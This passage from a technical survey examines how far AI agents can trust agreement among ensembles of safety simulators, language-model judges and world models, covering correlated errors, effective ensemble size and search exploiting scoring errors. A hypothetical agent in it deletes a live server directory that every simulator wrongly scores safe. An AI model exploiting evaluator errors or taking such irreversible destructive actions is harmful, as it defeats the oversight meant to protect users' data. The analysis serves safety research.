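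Agreement can also mislead an engineer choosing which simulators to keep. For classifiers, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that a model's disagreement with the consensus counts its private errors in full but subtracts the errors it shares with the consensus. A model that shares the majority's bias therefore looks better than it is. In the earlier variant of the server example where one simulator disagreed with the others, that simulator gave the score closest to the truth, and a rule for removing outliers would have removed that simulator.

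### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the error variance of one member, and let ρ = Var(c)/σ² be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the mean's error is then

Var(ē) = σ² [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J.

This formula is much older than the work on language-model judges. *DICE* (2021) gives a more general version from Ueda and Nakano (1996), with a separate term for the covariance between members. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl, 2020) uses the equal-correlation form to explain why averaging helps an ensemble of agents less when their errors are alike.

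The effective number of members is the number of independent simulators whose average would be equally accurate:

J_eff = J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ].

An ensemble of J simulators with correlation ρ is equivalent to J independent simulators when ρ = 0, and to only one when ρ = 1, however large J is. Four simulators with ρ = 0.65 are equivalent to 1.36 independent ones. Adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 1.54.

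The same calculation applies to yes-or-no judgments. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language-model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44. Errors in numerical estimates can be even more correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.70 and 0.95 for language-model agents' errors on order-of-magnitude questions. Even an unlimited number of such agents would be equivalent to only 1.43 independent ones at the lower correlation and 1.05 at the higher. The errors of action simulators could be more or less correlated than those of these models.

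### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

To use these formulas, an engineer has to know ρ, and therefore Var(c). Afrin and Shihab prove that the engineer cannot determine Var(c) from the members' scores without further assumptions.

Take any function h that assigns a number to each action. Now imagine a second world in which the true safety of action a is q(a) + h(a) and the error of every simulator is e_j(a) − h(a). In that world, simulator j gives the score

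(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j = s_j.

Every score is the same in both worlds, and so is any quantity computed from the scores, including the disagreement, the lowest score and the correlation between two simulators' scores. But the error of the mean is ē in one world and ē − h in the other. An agent therefore cannot determine from the scores alone which world it is in.

In the server example, let h be 0.93 for deleting "index_cache" and 0 for every other action. In the second world the directory really is a disposable cache, the deletion has a true safety of 0.98, and the mean score is exactly right. Forty more simulators would not separate the two worlds if their scores were also the same in both. A list of the programs that have files open in the directory would. (Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the candidates, so that the errors stay centred. A different average would only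 add a constant error to all the scores.)

An experiment with simulated people shows in practice that disagreement among models does not reveal the errors they share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. He attributed 58% of the error variance to errors that all six models shared. For each answer option, he then estimated the average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The mean absolute error in those five countries fell by a third, from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement did not change, because every model's estimate had moved by the same amount. Its AUROC for detecting estimates that were wrong by more than ten percentage points was 0.72 before the correction and 0.71 after it.

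Zerhoudi also found that disagreement revealed errors better in differences between two countries (AUROC 0.87) than in a single country's percentages (AUROC 0.71). An error shared by both countries cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This suggests that disagreement may be more useful to an agent that ranks actions than to one that compares each action's score with a fixed safety threshold. But the study did not involve search, which selects for actions whose errors differ from those of the alternatives.

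The proof allows any h, and assumptions that restrict h can weaken its conclusion. For example, if the truth can only be yes or no, q + h must also be yes or no. For this yes-or-no case, *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) estimates the accuracy of several classifiers from their votes alone by assuming that their errors are independent. Sometimes the equations have no solution, or only solutions that are complex or outside the range 0 to 1. Any of these results shows that the errors are correlated somewhere in the set of test items, but doesn't identify the items on which all the classifiers are wrong.

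A similar limit applies to repeated answers from one model. Suppose a model's wrong answers always spread evenly over three alternatives. No wrong answer can then make up more than a third of the samples, so any answer with a larger share must be right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) generalizes this to a threshold of 1/L, where L describes how widely the wrong answers scatter. An agent cannot compute L without knowing the right answer, so it cannot work out the threshold when choosing an action. If the only possible outcomes are "data lost" and "no data lost", there is only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and no level of agreement proves that the prediction is right.

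### What a search can exploit after averaging

Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overstatement, √(2v log K) with the natural logarithm, limits how far a search can exploit the error that remains after averaging. The bound leaves out any constant error shared by all the candidates in one situation.

The exact form of its condition on the errors is that E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. If ē has a normal distribution, v can be its variance. The selected action's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the K candidates, and for any λ > 0,

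E[max_k ē_k] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ_k E[exp(λē_k)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes the right side equal to √(2v log K). The candidates' errors do not have to be independent.

The table applies the bound to normal errors with σ² = 1 and K = 32 candidates. The last column gives the expected overstatement, 2.07 × v/√(1 + v), when the candidates' true qualities are also independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. The factor 2.07 is the average maximum of 32 standard normal draws.

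| Simulators | Correlation ρ | Effective number | Variance of the mean's error | Upper bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 2.26 | 1.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 2.12 | 1.05 |

With four simulators and an error correlation of ρ = 0.65, adding an unlimited number of similar simulators lowers the bound only from 2.26 to 2.12. Making the errors of the existing four independent would lower it to 1.32. Afrin and Shihab estimated the 0.65 from a rough fit to two reward models. Noise in their measure of true quality looks like shared error, so the real correlation may differ.

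In simulations with normal errors and 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the candidate with the largest error always wins, but in practice a good action with a smaller error often wins. Afrin and Shihab also show that the agent gives up at most 2√(2v log K) in quality by not choosing the best candidate. In the same simulations, the loss never exceeded 12% of that bound.

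Safety simulators may violate the assumption about tails. Suppose each action independently has a 5% chance of an error of 0.93 and otherwise has no error. The variance is 0.041, and using it as v with K = 20 gives a bound of 0.50. But a set of 20 candidates has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error, so the expected largest error, measured from the average error, is 0.55, which exceeds that bound. Rare, severe errors require a v larger than their variance, and these errors matter most for irreversible actions.

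A planner that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates needs a stronger assumption. Given everything the planner has seen, the next candidate's error must still average zero and have tails as light as before. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training against the same evaluators can break this condition by moving toward regions where the scores are less accurate. The exploiting policies in the earlier HalfCheetah and Hopper tests were trained this way.

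Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, applied similar reasoning to simulators that predict the results of robot actions from images. They ran each of a planner's final candidates in a physics engine to get the true outcomes. Between 35% and 83% of the variance in the simulators' cost errors came from an offset shared by all candidates in a situation, which could not change the choice. On a cube-moving task, further training reduced prediction error by 23% without improving the selected actions.

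Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues expect the winner's optimism among nearly tied candidates to grow in the same way as the bound, with the number of near ties in place of K. To reduce it, they averaged the standardized costs from three copies of a simulator trained with different random seeds, and added a penalty for disagreement. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target, success rose from 89.6% with one copy to 92.0% with three. With one copy and three times as many candidates, it was only 89.3%. The gain therefore came from combining models rather than from evaluating more candidates, but the comparison does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. They predict from their analysis that any error the three copies share remains after averaging.

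### When disagreement says nothing about the error

The formulas so far show that disagreement does not measure the error all members share. It could still indicate that error if actions with large shared errors also tended to have large disagreement, but under one simple model there is no such tendency. This result follows from Afrin and Shihab's setup and a standard property of normal distributions, though they do not prove it.

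Assume that c and the u_j are normal and independent, that all the u_j have the same variance, and that the errors do not depend on true safety q. Consider how far one member's error lies from the average, u_j − ū. Its covariance with the error of the mean is

Cov(u_j − ū, c + ū) = Cov(u_j, ū) − Var(ū) = Var(u)/J − Var(u)/J = 0.

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. The full set of differences u_1 − ū, …, u_J − ū is therefore independent of ē. D depends only on these differences, so it is independent of ē too. Because the errors do not depend on q, D is also independent of the mean score q + ē.

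If errors on different actions are also independent, the action with the highest mean score has the same distribution of disagreement D as a randomly drawn candidate, however much its score is overstated.

In this model, an agent that ranks actions by s̄ − λ√D subtracts a random penalty for disagreement that is unrelated to safety or error. With four simulators, ρ = 0.65, 32 candidates and λ = 1, the penalty lowers the selected action's expected overstatement by about 1%. It also lowers the action's expected true quality by about 1%, because the noise sometimes makes the agent pass over the action with the highest mean score. A larger λ would lower both further. Readers of a study that reported only the smaller overstatement could mistake it for successful error detection.

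This result depends on member-specific errors being normally distributed. If they are skewed, so that a simulator occasionally makes a very optimistic mistake and otherwise errs only slightly, high disagreement tends to accompany a mean score that is too high. Disagreement can then help reveal the members' own mistakes, but not the shared error c, which still cancels from every difference between members' scores.

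For disagreement to reveal a shared error, the two kinds of error have to grow large in the same places. Suppose each action has an error scale t(a), which is larger where the simulators have less data, and let e_j = t(c + u_j). For actions with a given t,

E[D | t] = t² Var(u)(J − 1)/J and E[ē² | t] = t² [Var(c) + Var(u)/J].

Both quantities grow with t². High disagreement therefore suggests that t is large, and that the shared error is large too, even though disagreement cannot measure that error directly. Penalizing disagreement can then help, because a search tends to select actions with large positive errors, and these are more common where t is large.

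Even then, disagreement understates the error. With four simulators and ρ = 0.65, the expected squared error is 2.8 times the expected disagreement, so a typical error is about 1.7 times the typical spread. Disagreement is also noisy. When t is fixed and the errors are normal, the standard deviation of D for four members is 82% of its mean, so a single high or low value of D is weak evidence about t.

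### The question between the two camps

Supporters and critics of disagreement penalties can both accept this mathematics. They disagree about whether shared and member-specific errors grow together on the actions a search selects. Only a comparison with true outcomes can settle that.

Several results from control favour the supporters. Lu, Ball and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between ensemble spread and prediction error, which would be unlikely if the two were independent. Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred simulated steps, even though the five members shared a trunk. In the same tests, the errors were larger than the spread implied, even at one step. One would expect this pattern if the errors that members share grow along with the errors they don't, and disagreement misses the shared ones.

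Other results show that the error members share can be large even where they disagree little. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at the left end of its range and is smooth on the right. Under the distribution they used, only about 18% of the training inputs fall in the left 40% of the range, so that part is harder to learn and also has less data. The members' predictions there were systematically wrong but hardly differed. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularization, a set of training techniques that favour simpler functions. All the members were trained with the same regularization, so they smoothed the curve in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of the noise in the data wrongly included much of this error.

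*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that the variance of its ensembles was no higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones about which a single model was equally uncertain. If variance measured a lack of knowledge, it should have been higher on the unfamiliar inputs.

In the disk-space example, whether disagreement reveals the error depends on why the simulators are wrong. Suppose the directory were called "vx7" and the training records contained nothing like it. The simulators' scores would be guesses, perhaps 0.95, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.20. The spread of 0.29 would correctly indicate that they had little information about the directory.

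The name "index_cache" has the opposite effect. The training records probably contain many harmless deletions of directories with "cache" in their names. All four simulators have learned from plenty of data the rule that such directories are safe to delete, so their member-specific errors are small. The rule fails here because of a fact about this server that is missing from all four simulators' inputs. More records of harmless cache deletions would bring the four scores even closer together without correcting the error. Records of services that keep live data in such directories might make some of the simulators disagree with the others, and checking the directory for open files could correct all four.

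## The case that uncertainty about a prediction is not a measure of danger

Supporters and critics of disagreement penalties argue about how well disagreement tracks prediction error, the difference between the state a simulator predicts and the state that follows. A third position is that even a perfect measure of this error would miss many dangerous actions. Harm usually depends on a few of the many variables in a predicted state, so most of the error can lie in variables unrelated to harm.

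The evidence is direct, since it comes from simulators used for control, but the two main studies both use small artificial worlds.

### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a self-driving car that predicts another car will stay in its lane. If the other car turns into the self-driving car's path, the mistake is dangerous. If it turns away, the prediction is also wrong, but the road ahead is clearer than expected.

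Danger also depends on how close the predicted outcome is to a limit. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot will pass an obstacle at distance m, and the error in that distance is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The probability of a collision is then Φ(−m/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.003% when m = 2 metres and τ = 0.5 metres, and 2.3% when m = 0.1 metres and τ = 0.05 metres. A penalty on τ alone would favour the second case, although a collision is about 700 times as likely.

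The same problem arises when a penalty adds up disagreement over all the variables in a predicted state. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the members' predictions, so that total disagreement is the sum of its diagonal entries. If harm changes smoothly with the state and g is its gradient, the members' disagreement about harm is approximately gᵀΣg. A variable that doesn't affect harm has a zero entry in g, so it adds nothing to gᵀΣg, but it still adds to the total.

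Suppose the simulators in the server example also predict how much space each action frees. They might disagree widely about compressing old logs, because the saving depends on what the logs contain, and agree about deleting "index_cache", because its size is known. A penalty on disagreement about the whole predicted state would then steer the agent from the harmless compression toward the deletion. The disagreement D(a) in the earlier server tables avoids this problem because it compares safety scores. The objection applies mainly to methods such as MOPO and MOReL, which penalize uncertainty about the next state.

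### A robot that collided more often with a disagreement penalty

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested such a penalty on a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena to reach a goal. The arena has eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and hitting one ends the episode. The robot measures distances with lidar, a laser sensor, but cannot directly observe how the obstacles are moving.

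The planner simulates K = 50 sequences of ten actions and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest score. The score is the predicted final distance to the goal, plus a small penalty for effort, plus λR, where R is a risk term. Wang kept the simulator and planner fixed and changed only R and its weight λ. Wang tested each combination on the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacles.

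The first risk term was disagreement, the spread of the states predicted by an ensemble of three simulators that differed only in their random seeds. The second came from a collision predictor, a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The third, a sensor margin, used the shortest distance to any obstacle along the simulated path. The fourth used the time until the distance to the nearest obstacle on that path fell below 0.4 metres. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

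| Weight λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Sensor margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUROC for collisions | 0.60 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |

According to Wang, the simulators disagreed most in open areas with little training data and less near obstacles the robot had already seen, which were easy to predict. Penalizing disagreement therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow corridors.

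### How much the navigation result supports

The rise from 26% to 34% amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and Wang reports no test of it. The paper's paired test (p < 0.0001) compares the disagreement penalty (34%) with the collision predictor (14%) at λ = 5. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise, and a 95% interval from 1 percentage point fewer collisions to 17 points more. A paired test could be more sensitive, and the rise would be significant at the 5% level if the penalty changed the outcome of at most 66 episodes, but the paper doesn't give that number. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the penalty didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

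Wang also calls disagreement "anti-correlated" with safety, in the sense that avoiding disagreement leads toward danger. The paper's statistics mostly show the opposite, with disagreement rising slightly as danger increases. The AUROC of 0.60 is slightly better than chance. Over about 50,000 visited states, disagreement had a correlation of 0.108 with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

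A weakly positive signal can still make a planner worse. Wang averaged disagreement over 20 actions in each state before computing the correlation, so it compares states, whereas the planner has to compare actions within one state. A penalty might also slow the robot and give the moving obstacles more time to hit it. The paper doesn't report episode lengths for this comparison, so readers can't check that explanation from the published results.

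The design also favours the alternatives. Without a risk term, the planner's cost function contains nothing about obstacles, so the disagreement penalty alone had to keep the robot away from them. In MOPO, the penalty corrects a predicted reward, which can already account for harm. The sensor margin supplies the missing information about obstacles, because Wang computes it from a map of them. Wang counts a collision when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle's edge, so the margin almost defines a collision and its AUROC of 1.00 is unsurprising.

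The collision predictor is a more useful comparison, because an agent could train one on its own history. But its listed inputs are the robot's position, velocities and action, and don't include the obstacles, which are in new random places in every episode. Those inputs alone don't show whether an obstacle is ahead, so the predictor's AUROC of 0.97 is hard to explain unless the description leaves something out. The starting collision rate of 26% is also unexplained. It matches none of the rates in the paper's comparison of four simulators without a risk term, which were 12%, 14%, 18% and, for the ensemble, 38%.

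Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent sees only part of the state and the harm changes abruptly, as in a collision. Wang expects disagreement penalties to work better where the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth, which fits the gains Yu and colleagues found with simulated runners. Deleting files is closer to the navigation task, because the agent can't see everything that uses a directory and the data are either kept or lost.

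### Equal errors with unequal consequences

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested the premise behind this position by controlling where a simulator's errors fell. In their 8-by-8 grid, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

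Each simulator applied the true rules and then added random noise to its prediction, with separate noise levels for the relevant and irrelevant variables. Eight levels of relevant noise and six of irrelevant noise gave 48 simulators, and the same planner used each one for 300 episodes. The table shows six of the simulators. Relevant noise is measured in grid cells and irrelevant noise on a scale from 0 to 1, so only the total errors are comparable.

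| Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Total prediction error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 37% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 37% |

Two simulators with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 had success rates of 97% and 37%. Across all 48 simulators, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for error in the relevant variables alone. Noise of up to a tenth of a cell in the relevant variables did not reduce success, because the planner rounds positions to whole cells.

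Noise in the irrelevant variables was harmless by design, because the planner never reads them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a planner working from images might react to irrelevant details. Their study measures how poor a guide total error can be. It doesn't test ensemble disagreement, because they measured true errors and used no ensemble.

A second task in the same grid is closer to a test of safety. The colour now determines which of two cells is the goal, and entering the wrong cell ends the run with a penalty. Noise on the colour reduced success from 97% to 82%, with 35 of 240 runs ending in the wrong cell. Equally strong noise on a variable that was still irrelevant had no effect on success, although it produced a slightly larger total error (0.333 against 0.310). Both simulators had reached 97% in the original task, where colour doesn't matter. Whether an error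 is dangerous therefore depends on the task as well as the simulator.

Among seven simulators that learned from data, however, neither total error nor relevant error reliably predicted planning success. Average error over relevant variables can also miss a rare event that the task depends on. In a separate case, a simulator trained on random moves had rarely seen the agent pick up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after a pickup, and the planner never reached the goal.

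Finding the relevant variables is also difficult. When Wang and colleagues estimated relevance from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Adding colour, an irrelevant variable, to the correct list weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Measuring disagreement about harm

Defenders of ensemble disagreement can reply that the planner should measure disagreement about predicted harm instead of about the whole predicted state. Some methods already do this. The planner in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four predictions of an action's future safety cost, so disagreement about harm raises the estimate. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) samples several plausible simulators and takes a pessimistic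 estimate of the safety cost across them.

In a related design, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for general uncertainty to each action's predicted harm and adjusts the penalty in response to the harm that actually occurs. This rule still heavily penalizes an action that is certain to cause harm, whereas Wang's disagreement penalty would have allowed it.

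Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, come closest to testing the reply. Their ensemble predicts from a camera image and a planned sequence of controls whether a robot will collide. The cautious estimate of the collision probability is

P̃ = L(μ + λσ), with L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' outputs before L turns them into probabilities. The planner multiplies P̃ by the square of the robot's speed, so the robot slows down where the ensemble is uncertain.

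Measuring the spread before the conversion avoids the problem described earlier, that probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for disagreement, but it would not have saved the data on the server. On this scale, the four original scores for deleting "index_cache" have a spread of 0.40, and the other four actions in the table have spreads between 0.43 and 0.49. The gap is much narrower than before, but the deletion still has the lowest disagreement, because the simulators share the error.

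In a simulated drone, the penalty on σ reduced the speed of crashes during training. To check whether any extra caution would have done the same, Kahn and colleagues replaced σ with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the drone safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but much worse at its task. The benefit therefore seems to have come from adding caution where the networks disagreed. On a real model car, the method led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with similar task performance, although this figure combines only two training runs per setting.

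These results support using disagreement about harm, but they don't show that it works better than disagreement about the next state. A direct test would run the same planner with the same ensemble twice, penalizing disagreement about the next state in one run and disagreement about predicted harm in the other, and compare the number of accidents. Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Wang made this comparison, and there may be no published study that did.

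### Learning harm from past outcomes

Both the reply and Wang's collision predictor need a model that predicts harm, and training one usually requires examples of harm. A robot can collect these by crashing at low speed, but an agent that deletes files can't be allowed to cause many real losses.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, collect the examples in practice environments where accidents do no harm. Their ensemble learns from these to predict catastrophes, and in a new environment the planner penalizes the average predicted probability of a catastrophe. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses moments when a human operator took over from a robot hand. Operators usually step in before a failure, so the model can learn about danger from cases where no damage occurred. On a server, commands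 that an administrator stopped could serve the same purpose.

A model trained on outcomes is still a simulator with errors, and a search will favour actions whose harm the model underestimates. Kahn and colleagues warn that such a model may predict that an unfamiliar, unsafe situation is safe, so they add the ensemble's spread to the prediction. The spread would give no warning about "index_cache" if all the ensemble members had learned from the same harmless cache deletions.

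## How often separate models make the same mistake

How far an agent can trust agreement among simulators depends on ρ, the correlation between two simulators' errors. Few researchers have measured ρ for learned simulators. Most measurements come from language models that answer questions, grade text or forecast events, so they are indirect evidence about simulators.

### Correlations between language models' errors

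*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average across pairs of models, compared with 13% for models that pick wrong answers at random. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

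This measure does not show how often both models are wrong on the same question. When there are only two possible outcomes, such as data lost or not lost, two models that are both wrong about an action always give the same answer. The important question is then whether they are wrong about the same actions.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how strongly errors correlate across nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On two similar data sets and a task of choosing the better of two answers, they were equivalent to between 1.99 and 2.48 independent judges.

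All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error. Disagreement still helped predict mistakes, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items with at least one dissenting vote and on 9.1% of unanimous items. About 90% of the majority's mistakes came with a dissent. But judges dissented on 68% of all items, so an agent that stopped at every dissent would stop on most of them.

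Some items are hard for everyone, which could make even unrelated judges err together. Kohli simulated judges who voted independently but had the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72%, and difficulty explained only 7% of the gap. The right answer may also be debatable on items that divide people. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.67 independent ones.

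Correlations are higher when models predict numbers or events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 for three companies' models on 568 forecasts of real events. Forecasting resembles simulating an action, but part of this correlation comes from chance. If an event with a 30% probability happens, every forecaster who correctly gave it 30% is off by 0.7. Chance affects human forecasters in the same way, but the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for them, though these come from earlier research.

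In Zerhoudi's survey experiment, all six models shared 58% of the error variance, and about two-thirds of that shared part was constant across countries. If the countries are like candidate actions, only the other third, about 20% of the total error variance, could change which action a search selects.

### Why pairwise correlation does not settle how often all models fail

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations between their errors don't determine how often all of them are wrong together. The proof compares two panels of three models. In both panels, each model is wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated. The three models are never all wrong together in one panel, but they are all wrong together a quarter of the time in the other.

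The same thing can happen with correlations close to the measured ones. Suppose three simulators predict whether each of 100 actions is safe. In both panels below, each simulator is wrong about 20 actions, and any two are wrong about 10 of the same actions. Every pair therefore has an error correlation of 0.375, and each panel is equivalent to 1.71 independent simulators.

| Number of actions | Panel A | Panel B |
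|---|---|---|
| No simulator wrong | 70 | 60 |
| One wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Split votes | 30 | 30 |
| Split votes in which the majority is wrong | 30 | 0 |

Both panels produce 30 split votes. In panel A, the majority is wrong in every split vote and right in every unanimous one, so disagreement identifies all of its mistakes without false alarms. In panel B, the majority is right in every split vote, and all ten of its mistakes are unanimous. An engineer who knew only the error rates and correlations could not tell which panel the agent was using.

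Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 competition mathematics problems that every model attempted. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The measured rate is quite uncertain because it rests on 17 cases, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

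The gap widens as the number of models grows. Chen explains it by supposing that on a fraction π of questions all models fail, and that on the rest each fails independently with probability α. All m models then fail together at the rate

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below π.

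The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. Five language-model judges graded the free answers by majority vote, and stricter or more lenient grading rules put the number of joint failures anywhere from 3 to 19. A simulator usually has to describe an outcome without a list of options, so multiple-choice results may understate how often simulators fail together.

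However, models that all fail a question don't always give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On those questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Disagreement can therefore reveal some joint failures if the possible outcomes are more detailed than "safe" and "unsafe".

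### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence indicates that separate models do make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards to estimate how agreement on wrong answers depends on the traits of the two models. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added 8. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 13 points, and coming from the same company added only 2.

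Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the rate at which two models agree and c_exp is the rate for independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions agree on 81.3% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 90%, κ is 0.46.

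Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both of their benchmarks, κ rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Similarly, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language-model judges from the leading companies were more accurate than open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, but shared more of their remaining errors.

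*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The deviation scores of its two best models were nearly uncorrelated over 62 tasks (0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. But the result for strong models comes from only one pair.

Mistakes in the answer keys could also create a false trend. Accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong, and because they make few other errors, such questions are a larger share of their total. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of items as possibly mislabelled, and removing them barely changed the shared errors. But the paper tested small models, and the effect should be larger for strong ones.

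Stronger simulators make more similar errors, but this doesn't make them less safe overall. Suppose two weak simulators are each wrong on 30 of 100 actions, and both are wrong on 12. Two strong simulators are each wrong on 10, and both are wrong on 6. The strong pair makes half as many joint mistakes. But when one weak simulator is wrong, the other is right 60% of the time, so their disagreement can reveal the error. For the strong pair, the figure is 40%. As simulators improve, an agent encounters fewer errors, but disagreement reveals a smaller share of them.

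### How much independence different models provide

Language models share errors partly because developers train them on much of the same public text, so they can all learn a false rule that is common in that text. Models can also share a pretrained base or an architecture, which makes the same patterns easy or hard for them to learn.

Developers don't always disclose what their models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two. An engineer who combined these models for diversity would have gotten almost none.

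The table shows how error correlation changes when the members come from more varied sources. The last column gives the number of independent models equivalent to four such members, calculated from each pair of correlations.

| Change in the ensemble | Error correlation | Worth of four members |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model → different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.80 → 0.42 | 1.18 → 1.77 |
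| Same family → different families, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 → 0.46 | 1.55 → 1.68 |
| Same family → different families, harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 → 0.38 | 1.81 → 1.87 |
| Same family → different families, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.44 → 0.39 | 1.73 → 1.85 |
| Gemini judges only → judges from different companies (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 → 0.42 | 1.82 → 1.77 |

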